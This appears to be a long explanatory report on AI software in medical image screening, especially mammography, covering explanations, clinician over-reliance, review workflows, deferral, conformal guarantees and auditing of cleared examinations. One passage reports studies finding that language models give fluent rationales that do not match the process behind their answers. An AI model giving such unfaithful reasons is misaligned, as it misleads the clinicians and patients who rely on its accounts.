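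This is close to how radiologists explain cases to each other. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 96% of participants said they point to important imaging features when explaining a diagnosis to colleagues. Early clinical results are encouraging but modest. Ud Din and colleagues include an obstetric ultrasound study in which 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of this kind useful in 72.4% of cases.

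### Altered images, stated confidence and written reasons

A counterfactual image shows the smallest change that would have reversed the software's result. For a mammogram labelled normal, it might show the same breast with a denser, more irregular patch. This reveals what the model is sensitive to, and running the software on the altered image is an easy basic check of whether the result reverses. But the program that generates the image can also introduce other changes, so a radiologist may not be able to tell which ones mattered.

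Counterfactual images did well in the largest preference experiment that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, but its 118 participants were not experts. When radiologists chose which explanations they wanted from a list, counterfactuals came last, at 33%.

The software's stated confidence estimates how likely a result is to be right, but doesn't explain the result. It should be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of patients given a 10% risk of cancer should turn out to have it. Software can be well calibrated on average and still assign high confidence to a wrong result for a particular patient. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends showing confidence to pathologists, but notes that measuring the effect on their training would take a dedicated long-term study.

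Language models that analyse images can now write out reasons in full sentences. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists noted that a label such as "pneumothorax" still left them to find and describe the abnormality, whereas a written rationale saved them substantial time. With *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time radiologists reported for reading a CT scan and writing the report fell from 26 to 13 minutes.

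Part of that saving may be time radiologists would otherwise have spent checking. They said they had missed no findings in their own review, but they could not have reported a finding that both they and the software missed. The paper describes the results as preliminary perceptions and says accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

A model's fluent explanation may also not match the process that produced its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this mismatch in the text a language model wrote before its answer. Users often see only a summary of that text, sometimes written by a smaller model. A direct test is to change the feature cited in the explanation and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives a spiky edge as its reason for flagging suspected cancer, but gives the same answer after the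 edge has been smoothed, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This conclusion goes further than the evidence they cite, since an unfaithful rationale can still direct a radiologist to a finding she can check on the image. Such a rationale gives her much less reason to accept a claim that there is nothing to find.

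### Why a normal result is hard to explain

A heat map for a suspicious result highlights an area the radiologist can examine. A normal result depends on the absence of disease anywhere in the image, so there is no lesion to highlight. For a normal breast, Grad-CAM may give an almost blank map of the malignancy score. A developer could instead map the evidence that lowers the score, but that evidence would probably cover most of the breast. If the viewing software rescales each map so that its strongest point appears red, even a normal breast will have a red spot.

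A blank map also does little to help clinicians find a cancer the software missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the software labelled about 5,960 examinations normal, including 3.5 with cancer. To reveal those 3.5, their maps would have to look different from the others. But if a tumour had no influence on the software's score, a faithful map will leave it blank, just as in a healthy breast.

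The exception is a tumour that raised the score without taking it over the threshold. A heat map could then show a faint spot worth examining. How often this happens will vary between models. In Jaheen's study, one network's occlusion maps gave the tumour no weight 17 percentage points more often in dense breasts than in others. The study's data contained only lesions that a radiologist had found, so it excluded the hardest cases.

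*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro et al., 2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make a result take less effort to verify than to accept blindly. A mark on a suspected tumour does this, because the radiologist can examine one spot. To verify a normal result, she has to search the whole image, which is the work the software was meant to save.

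Under rule-out, where nobody opens the case, an explanation might at most help an investigator later, after a cancer has come to light.

### What a viewer could show instead

Software could list the findings it had checked for and excluded, such as masses, calcifications and distorted tissue, with a score for each. "No calcifications" is easier to dispute than "normal", because the reader knows what to look for. It would cover only findings that the developers had included, though, and a long list of negatives might make a hurried reader even less likely to search.

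The viewer could also report whether the image was good enough to analyse. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an ultrasound experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but a result based on a poor image needs a warning. In mammography, the viewer could warn that the image is blurred or does not show the whole breast.

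Showing how far a score is from the threshold would also be useful. If readers saw the exact score behind a "low" label and the cancer rate among past examinations with similar scores, they could take more time over examinations near the threshold.

Images unlike those the model was trained on, perhaps because of a new scanner or an unusual implant, are still a problem. Software can give such an image a very low score, whose distance from the threshold would be falsely reassuring. The software needs a separate measure of how unfamiliar the image is, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that software explicitly give no result for inputs it does not support.

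These additions show when a normal result is less reliable, which may be more useful than justifying the result. Evidence that they help readers catch missed findings is still lacking.

The people affected may care more about keeping a clinician involved than about technical explanations such as heat maps. At Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six workshops with clinicians, patients, students and other staff. Participants most often rated human review of automated decisions as critical (84%), and a short briefing on technical explanations did not substantially change what they required. The panel was small and self-selected.

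### Heat maps did not offset a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the largest clinical experiment on explanations, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Participants saw eight written cases with chest X-rays, two without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the investigators used a deliberately biased model. About half of the participants also saw heat maps.

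Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps appeared to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. They may have helped modestly, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

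This was a favourable test for heat maps, because the model's faults were visible in them. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Rejecting the result still required a lot of inference. A clinician had to notice that the colour lay on bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and conclude that it had not found pneumonia.

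### What other clinical studies found

In the studies collected by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence much more consistently than they improved safety. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Of the six studies that tested safety, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the software's results even though the investigators had chosen cases it got wrong.

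The review also includes 23 studies in which diagnostic decisions improved, but some of that improvement came from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one of these studies, neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer alone, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The further gain with heat maps was not statistically significant. An experiment that compares explained AI with no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

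Most of the evidence is also weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 studies at high risk of bias. One of the better studies gave 45 emergency physicians AI with Grad-CAM in their routine work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another study, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

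The two studies that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to counter over-reliance. One presented contrasting arguments, and the other made the AI's advice harder to accept without thought. These explanations may have helped more by changing how clinicians made judgments than by revealing anything about the model.

### Citations that support the wrong answer

Language models can support their answers with citations that clinicians can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered written questions unaided. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer and could revise their own.

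Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's response, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their reactions differed sharply depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Citation judged supportive | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
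| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The abstract says that support increased the adoption of correct advice and reduced resistance to wrong advice, but the study shows only an association because the investigators did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see the citation as supporting it. Wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible to begin with. The second row covers only 48 decisions, although a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

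Relying on the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions with a supportive citation and 65.8% of those without one. But CORA got 24 of the 192 questions with three raters wrong, and these percentages imply that about 11 of those wrong answers had a citation that most of the raters found supportive. A physician who doubted only the answers without supportive citations would have had no warning of nearly half the errors.

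The physicians were reading text, so the percentages do not apply to mammography. The same problem could arise there if a reader treats a plausible mark or a similar past case as independent confirmation of the software's result.

### Explanations and general agreement with AI

An explanation can improve decisions by helping people accept correct advice or by helping them override wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their participants were 240 adults recruited online in Germany and Austria, not clinicians, and they judged whether used cars were overpriced. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars.

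Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy still improved because most of the advice was right. Used-car prices have little in common with X-rays, but explanations for X-rays could also raise accuracy simply by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

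Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. With this display, they overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% without it. The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. A hospital that displays several outputs from one product should therefore not assume that readers will treat them as a single opinion.

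Other experiments with lay participants are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 online participants sorted written radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers assessed an AI's fact-checks and found the underlying documents more useful than the AI's explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. For a radiologist, the underlying evidence is the scan, which suggests that an explanation is most useful when it leads her to look at the scan again.

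### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

Explanations have been more clearly useful to people investigating a model than to clinicians deciding about one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The visit was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The prediction could fail at a hospital with different religious customs, or if visiting patterns changed.

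In the best-known imaging example, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and generated images to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers near the edge of the image, and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

In both examples, researchers were looking for faults and could examine the model across many patients, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had to diagnose one patient at a time. A single explanation may also look similar whether the result is right or wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features contributing most to correct and incorrect predictions can overlap, and recommends comparing how often they appear in each group. A radiologist cannot make that comparison while reading a scan, but a hospital can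 ask for it before buying the software.

### Validation or interpretable models

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to make individual decisions safer, and that thorough validation is a more direct safeguard. *To explain or not to explain?* similarly sets out the argument that clinicians often use information from trusted sources without fully knowing how it was produced, so a model's proven accuracy should matter more to them than an explanation of how it works. It adds that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise and lead clinicians to mistake correlation for causation.

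The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a different conclusion from the weakness of explanations, arguing in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasoned that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the opaque model could replace it. She also disputes the view, which Selvaraju and colleagues repeat, that interpretable models are typically less accurate.

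The experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues' argument about how clinicians use heat maps. They provide less evidence about Rudin's proposal, because most of them tested explanations added to opaque models. The little evidence on interpretable models is mixed. In one of the two ProtoPNet studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, explanations raised confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, so even a faithful explanation can persuade a clinician to accept a wrong result.

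Validation can also mislead, because a model will appear accurate if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. *Mask of Truth* notes that reliance on irrelevant regions leads researchers to overestimate their models, which then do poorly on external data. The COVID-19 models needed both testing at other hospitals, which can reveal that something is wrong, and explanations, which can help find the cause.

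The case for putting validation first is strongest for rule-out, although interpretability could still help the people who choose and test the product. When the software clears a woman's mammogram, her protection depends on how often it misses cancers in patients like her, scanned on similar equipment.

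## Arranging the review so that clinicians judge for themselves

The clinician sees the software's explanation together with its result, so she already knows the answer when she weighs the reasons for it. A programme can instead withhold the answer until she has formed an opinion from the images alone, so that there are two separate judgements to compare.

Arranging the review this way usually takes more reading time. Hovda and colleagues measured a mean of 41 seconds per reading in Norway, well above the median of 25 because a few examinations take much longer than the rest. They put the average consensus discussion at 2 minutes 12 seconds with two or three radiologists present, which comes to about 5.5 minutes of radiologists' time, or about as much as eight readings.

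The table applies these times to 1,000 examinations, 7.2% of which go to consensus under ordinary double reading. For software as a separate reader, the assumed arbitration rate is 60% higher, as Kelly and colleagues found. The last row uses review times from GEMINI, a Scottish study that de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The totals are rough because they combine rates and times from different countries.

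| Arrangement | Order of work | Radiologists' time |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without software | Two readings, then consensus on suspicious cases | 29 hours |
| Result shown after the reading | Each reader forms an opinion, turns on the result and looks again | 29 hours, plus 3 for every 5 seconds of looking again |
| Opinion recorded first | Each reader enters an opinion, the viewer locks it and shows the result, and she confirms or changes her opinion | As above, plus the time to enter opinions |
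| Software as a separate reader | One radiologist and the software read independently, then humans arbitrate | 22 hours |
| Software re-examines cleared cases | Double reading and consensus as usual, then senior readers review the software's alerts | 32 hours |

### Reading before the result appears

MASAI's readers looked at each examination before turning on the software's marks, but they had already seen the software's score in the worklist. To keep the first reading independent, a programme has to remove the score from the worklist and stop hurried readers from turning on the marks straight away.

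A viewer can let a clinician judge for herself by withholding the AI's result until she has entered an opinion. It stores her opinion before and after she sees the result, so the programme can count how often the AI changed a right judgement into a wrong one. But recording an opinion does not guarantee that she will stick to it. Physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet some still gave up right answers when the AI was wrong.

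PRAIM's safety net took less work because it prompted a radiologist to look again at only a few examinations. This kind of alert can raise a new suspicion but cannot lead her to dismiss one she already has. She could still become less careful in her first reading if she comes to rely on the alerts and is reassured when none appears.

### Software as a separate reader

When software replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist reads without seeing the software's result, and human arbitrators settle disagreements. Kelly and colleagues estimated that this would cut total reader time by 32%, counting each arbitration as five readings. If each arbitration counts as eight readings, the Norwegian ratio, the saving in the table is about 25%.

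The time saved also depends on local arbitration rules. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared two English centres. Software raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every case either reader wanted to recall. The paper reports that overall reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Its counts of readings and arbitrations imply a reduction of about 34%, and less once two humans read the 8.7% of examinations that the software could not process.

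More recalls could use up all the time saved. Hovda and colleagues calculate that replacing one reader would free about 3.3 working years of radiologists' time across Norway. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessing the additional women would take 4.6 working years.

This arrangement leaves one human reader where there had been two. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, 35 of the 40 cancers lost by dropping the second human reader were high-risk. To gain the software's extra detections without this loss, a programme has to keep both readers and add the software.

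### GEMINI and the third-reader study

GEMINI used this arrangement in NHS Grampian's routine screening service in 2023. Readers and arbitrators worked as usual and could not see the software's output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions outlined. These senior readers were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

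*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tested a similar arrangement at six German sites, except that the software's alerts went to the ordinary consensus meeting, where everyone could see them.

| | GEMINI | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Cancers found by human reading alone | 106 | 105 |
| Cancers found with the software added | 117 | 115 |
| Detection per 1,000 women | 9.7 to 10.7 | 6.8 to 7.5 |
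| Women recalled | 4.5% to 5.0% | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Extra cases for discussion | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra recalls | 55 | 149 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

Detection rose by about a tenth in both studies, but the German programme recalled three times as many women for each extra cancer found. Clinicians at its meetings recalled 17% of the cases that only the software had flagged, while the senior reviewers in Scotland recalled 4%. The Scottish reviewers may have been better at recognising false alarms, or they may have dismissed more cancers. The two studies also used different products and thresholds.

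In GEMINI, 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. If each review took the midpoint of its recorded time band, all 1,345 took roughly 12 hours. With two or three people present, that is 24 to 35 hours of readers' time, or two or three hours per extra cancer. The 55 recalls add more time, five hours per extra cancer, if each takes a radiologist one hour, the figure Hovda and colleagues use.

The German study did not report reading times. If its consensus cases took as long as the Norwegian average, the extra discussions would take about 8 hours per additional cancer, and the extra recalls would take another 15 hours.

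The types of cancer the software finds and misses also matter. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a slow-growing type, and some might never have caused harm. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative ones, which tend to be aggressive. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep both human readers.

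De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to recover the added time. In their primary workflow, the software replaces the second reader whenever neither it nor the first reader recommends recall, and senior readers still review its alerts. Detection rises by 10.4% with almost no change in recalls. The saving of up to 31% of human readings assumes one arbitrator per alert. With the two or three used in GEMINI, it falls to 25% or 19%, respectively. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would be just as careful without a human second reader.

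The software could not read roughly a tenth of the examinations, so the gains across the whole programme would be smaller. The paper has some vendor-affiliated authors, but the vendor had no access to the workspace used for the main analysis.

### When arbitrators dismiss a correct alert

Hiding the result protects the first readings, but someone still has to decide what to do with an alert. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows how much can be lost in that decision. It followed women for 39 months, and 371 cancers appeared in that time as interval cancers or at the next screen.

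| Later cancers flagged at the original screen | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and the software | 124 | 31 |

The software arrangement had flagged 73 more of these cancers than two humans had, but only 10 more led to a recall. Arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer, including those whose cancer was found at the original screen.

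The arbitrators had a difficult job. Of the 8,732 cases they reviewed, 8,148 showed no cancer, and they correctly dismissed about three-quarters of the software's false alarms. Some of the correct alerts were also poor evidence. Among 84 cancers whose location was known and whose alerts were overruled, the software had marked the wrong place in 36. The woman did have cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the marked spot had good reason to reject the alert. In another 20, the software had marked the tumour along with harmless areas.

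Earlier mammograms probably also contributed. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software. In GEMINI, reviewers attributed 54% of their dismissals to a lack of notable change since the last mammogram. Relying on that comparison is usually sensible. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had scored in their top 5% but that showed no cancer over up to six years. Two radiologists, who knew that none of the women had cancer, rated 93% of the mammograms normal when they had earlier images and 58% when they did not. But comparison with earlier images can mislead radiologists about a cancer that grows slowly.

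A second Norwegian review suggests that some correct alerts are nearly impossible to confirm by eye. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied 61 women whose cancers were found at screening. At least one of two AI models had given each woman a score in its top 10% at both of her previous screens. Four years before diagnosis, the commercial model had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of the 43 women it had scored highly. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear saw nothing at that site in 13 of the 26, and only non-specific signs in another 10. Results for the other model were similar.

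This was not a test of live arbitration, and the women were selected because the software had scored them highly twice. But if experts cannot see a tumour even when they know where to look, an arbitrator who dismisses the alert is following the visible evidence. Better discussion of the same image would not help much. MRI or contrast-enhanced mammography might help, but offering it to every woman whose score is in the top 10% would overwhelm a screening service, and about 93% of those examinations do not involve cancer.

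Programmes can still reduce avoidable dismissals. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* suggests showing the type of lesion and a confidence value for each mark, letting the software use earlier images, and telling readers which alerts turned out to be cancer. It also mentions sending women straight to recall when the software's confidence value is very high. A simpler change may be to remove alerts based only on calcifications with lesion scores below 75, since the German study found no cancers among them. Arbitrators would then have fewer false alarms to dismiss, though a larger study would need to confirm that this is safe.

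It would also help to record why an arbitrator dismissed an alert. According to Schiaffino and colleagues, radiologists may overrule AI without explaining why in their report. That is reasonable for an optional aid, but a programme that relies on arbitration as its safeguard needs the reasons to learn from dismissals that turn out to be wrong.

In GEMINI, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed alerts were correct, because the three-year follow-up is not available. Human readers had already decided against recall for four of the 11 extra cancers during ordinary arbitration. These four were found only because the software's alert led to another review.

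### Sending only uncertain cases to a clinician

In all these arrangements, at least one clinician reads every examination. With deferral, however, the software acts on high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a clinician without giving a result. The simplest version uses two thresholds. The software reports examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal and sends those above the upper threshold straight to consensus, while radiologists read those in between.

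A German study of more than a million mammograms, which Schiaffino and colleagues summarise, tested software that referred uncertain cases to radiologists. The software alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but the two together were more accurate than the radiologists alone and reduced their workload.

Extending the band to lower scores lets a reader see more of the cancers the software would miss, but each step takes more time for less benefit. Suppose 70 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the 500 highest-scoring examinations, which include 50 of the cancers, go straight to consensus. One radiologist reads the band at 41 seconds per examination and finds 60% of the cancers in it. The distribution of scores is invented, but the middle option roughly matches the earlier example in which software cleared 60% of examinations and missed 3.5 cancers.

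| Examinations cleared unread | Examinations in the band | Reading time | Cancers cleared unread | Cancers missed in the band | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 2,000 | 23 hours | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 6,000 | 3,500 | 40 hours | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 4,000 | 5,500 | 63 hours | 1.0 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 0 | 9,500 | 108 hours | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Widening the band from 2,000 to 3,500 examinations takes about 7 hours of reading per additional cancer found. The next step takes 15 hours per cancer, and reading everything takes 76 hours. The last figure is probably too low, because a reader is likely to find fewer than 60% of the cancers that received the lowest scores.

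GEMINI shows the same pattern with real alerts. At a stricter threshold, the senior readers would have reviewed 896 cases and found 10 cancers, or one per 90 reviews. The threshold used in the study led to 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls, but only one more cancer was found.

### Learning when to defer

A fixed band depends only on the software's score. But a clinician may be no better than the software on some uncertain cases, and much better on some that the software scores confidently. Learned deferral uses past cases for which the diagnosis, the software's score and the clinician's decision are all known. In a simple form, it defers a case with score *s* when the clinician's expected cost is lower than the software's:

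expected cost at *s* = *c* × probability of a miss at *s* + probability of a false alarm at *s*

Here *c* is the number of false alarms the programme would accept to avoid one miss.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, was an influential early system of this kind. In a simulation with past UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it improved results with only three of five commercial products. Deferral cannot help much if a product's scores do not distinguish its reliable results from its unreliable ones.

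Other methods estimate uncertainty more directly. The method in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) deferred 36% of patients when diagnosing fluid around the lungs. A method without uncertainty information had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system for staging liver scarring reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

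Many of these results come from simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes itself as the first test of learned deferral on medical images with real readers' annotations. It also lets the system choose, for each case, whether to decide alone, defer to a clinician who sees the AI's guidance, or defer to one who does not. The system could therefore withhold guidance where it tends to mislead.

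Learned deferral restores clinician review only for the cases it defers. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, no clinician opens the case, just as under rule-out. The system also learns from how clinicians performed on the mix of cases they read before deferral was introduced, and they may read differently when every case they receive is hard.

### A guaranteed miss rate and the assumption behind it

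Conformal prediction sets the thresholds so that the error rate stays below the programme's chosen limit. It works with any model and needs only a calibration set of diagnosed cases that the developers did not use for training.

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 women with cancer, and the programme will accept clearing 5% of cancers. It ranks the 99 scores and uses the fifth lowest as its lower threshold. If the next woman with cancer resembles the others, she is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that she scores below the threshold is 5 in 100. In general, with *n* cancers and an accepted miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

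*k* = α × (*n* + 1), rounded down

The programme can set the upper threshold in the same way, using data from women without cancer, and it defers the examinations that fall between the two thresholds. A stricter limit needs more data. With α at 1%, *k* is zero unless the calibration set has at least 99 cancers, and finding that many means screening about 14,000 women at a prevalence of 0.7%.

The software should be calibrated separately on women with cancer. The standard guarantee covers all cases together, and cancer is so rare that software could meet a 95% target while missing every cancer. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in checks on identity photographs. The software's set of possible answers included the right one as often as intended overall, but in as few as about 40% of cases for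 photographs that broke a rule. Separate calibration raised that figure to about 90%. Even then, the guarantee is an average, so protection can still vary between patients.

The guarantee also requires new cases and calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistics. Drift breaks this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when the images or the mix of diagnoses change. Calibrating on cancers alone protects against a change in how common cancer is, but not against a new scanner that shifts the scores cancers receive.

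Coverage can fall far below its target. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage ranged from 12% to 100% against a target of 90%. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on a different patient population, and coverage fell to between 22% and 25% against the same target. Two of those models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients. A system that deferred only when it had more than one possible answer would have sent almost no patients to a clinician, even though most of its answers were wrong.

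*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that restoring the guarantee after such a change requires reweighting or new calibration data. New data would have to come from recent patients with known diagnoses, including women whose cancers the software scored low. Those women are hard to identify when nobody reads the examinations the software clears.

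## Auditing the examinations that no clinician read

The assessment clinic usually discovers the mistake when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, but there is no such check when software clears an examination that shows a cancer. The woman gets a letter saying that her screen was normal. Because no clinician reads the examination and no biopsy is done, the programme's records look the same as they would if the software had been right.

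An audit limited to the examinations that radiologists read cannot measure how many cancers the software misses. In the earlier batch of 10,000 women, the software sent 66.5 cancers for reading and cleared 3.5. Until symptoms or a later screen reveal those 3.5, the only diagnosed cancers are the ones the software sent for reading, so calculating its sensitivity from them would give 100% instead of 95%.

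A decline in the software's performance would be just as hard to see. If the software began to miss 7 cancers instead of 3.5, the number of cancers sent for reading would fall from 66.5 to 63, but chance alone moves that number by about eight from one batch to the next.

An audit provides the missing information about the software's errors. Clinicians read a sample of the examinations that the software cleared, and the programme uses their findings to estimate how many of the rest were wrongly cleared.

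### Drawing and reading the sample

The audit sample has to be random. If staff picked the cases, they would tend to choose ones that already worried them or ones from quiet days, and the estimate would apply only to cases like those. A computer can instead select one in ten examinations at random as the software clears them, and send those to a radiologist.

The sampled examinations then go into the ordinary worklist with nothing to identify them. A radiologist who knows that an examination is an audit case also knows that the software classified it as normal, and may search it less carefully. In Córdoba, a 10% sample would have added about 2,000 examinations to the 11,384 that radiologists were already reading, so about one in seven of the examinations they read would have been an audit case.

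Even without a label, an audited examination can be recognizable from the software's marks. Some image viewers show marks only on examinations with higher scores, so a missing mark would reveal that the examination is part of the audit. The radiologist should therefore record her opinion of every examination before any marks appear.

The programme also has to decide whether patients wait for the audit reading. Waiting makes little difference in breast screening, where the first human reading at the London sites came after about two days anyway. It matters more at a clinic where the examining physician acts on the software's result at once. If the clinic releases the result first, it has to be ready to withdraw a "normal" report that the patient has already received.

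Audit readers raise false alarms too, so a suspicious finding in the sample does not prove that the software missed a cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists read 154,891 examinations that were tagged "normal". At the rates they recorded, an audit of 10,000 such examinations would lead to about 520 consensus discussions, 123 recalls and five biopsies, and would find one cancer. Nearly all the recalled women would be healthy, and nobody would have recalled them without the audit, which is a reason not to make the sample larger than the programme needs.

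Adjudicators settle the disagreements, preferably without seeing the software's score. They need a written definition of a miss before they start. In the silent trial by Storey and colleagues, the error rate among cleared chest X-rays was 6% under one definition and 0.25% under another.

When the adjudicators confirm a miss, the programme contacts the patient and corrects the report. This helps only the patients in the sample. Three misses in a 10% sample suggest about 27 more in the 90% of examinations that nobody has read.

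US laboratory regulations offer a possible model for handling those patients. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a laboratory whose control materials fail a check must re-evaluate all patient results from the failed run and all those since the last acceptable run. The equivalent for rule-out software would be for clinicians to read every examination it had cleared since the last satisfactory audit. At the five NHS hospitals, that could mean reading about 11,200 X-rays if audits were yearly, or about 2,800 if they were quarterly.

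### How many clean readings show that misses are rare

Suppose that radiologists read *n* cleared examinations and find no misses. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* clean readings in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show that the miss rate is below 0.25%, or one in 400, a hospital needs about 1,200 readings that find no misses.

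It also needs some luck. Even if the true rate were only half as high, at 0.125%, a sample of 1,200 would contain no misses just 22% of the time. Each miss that turns up raises the number of readings required:

| Misses found | 95% upper bound | Readings needed to show a rate below 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1,200 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1,900 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2,520 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 3,100 |

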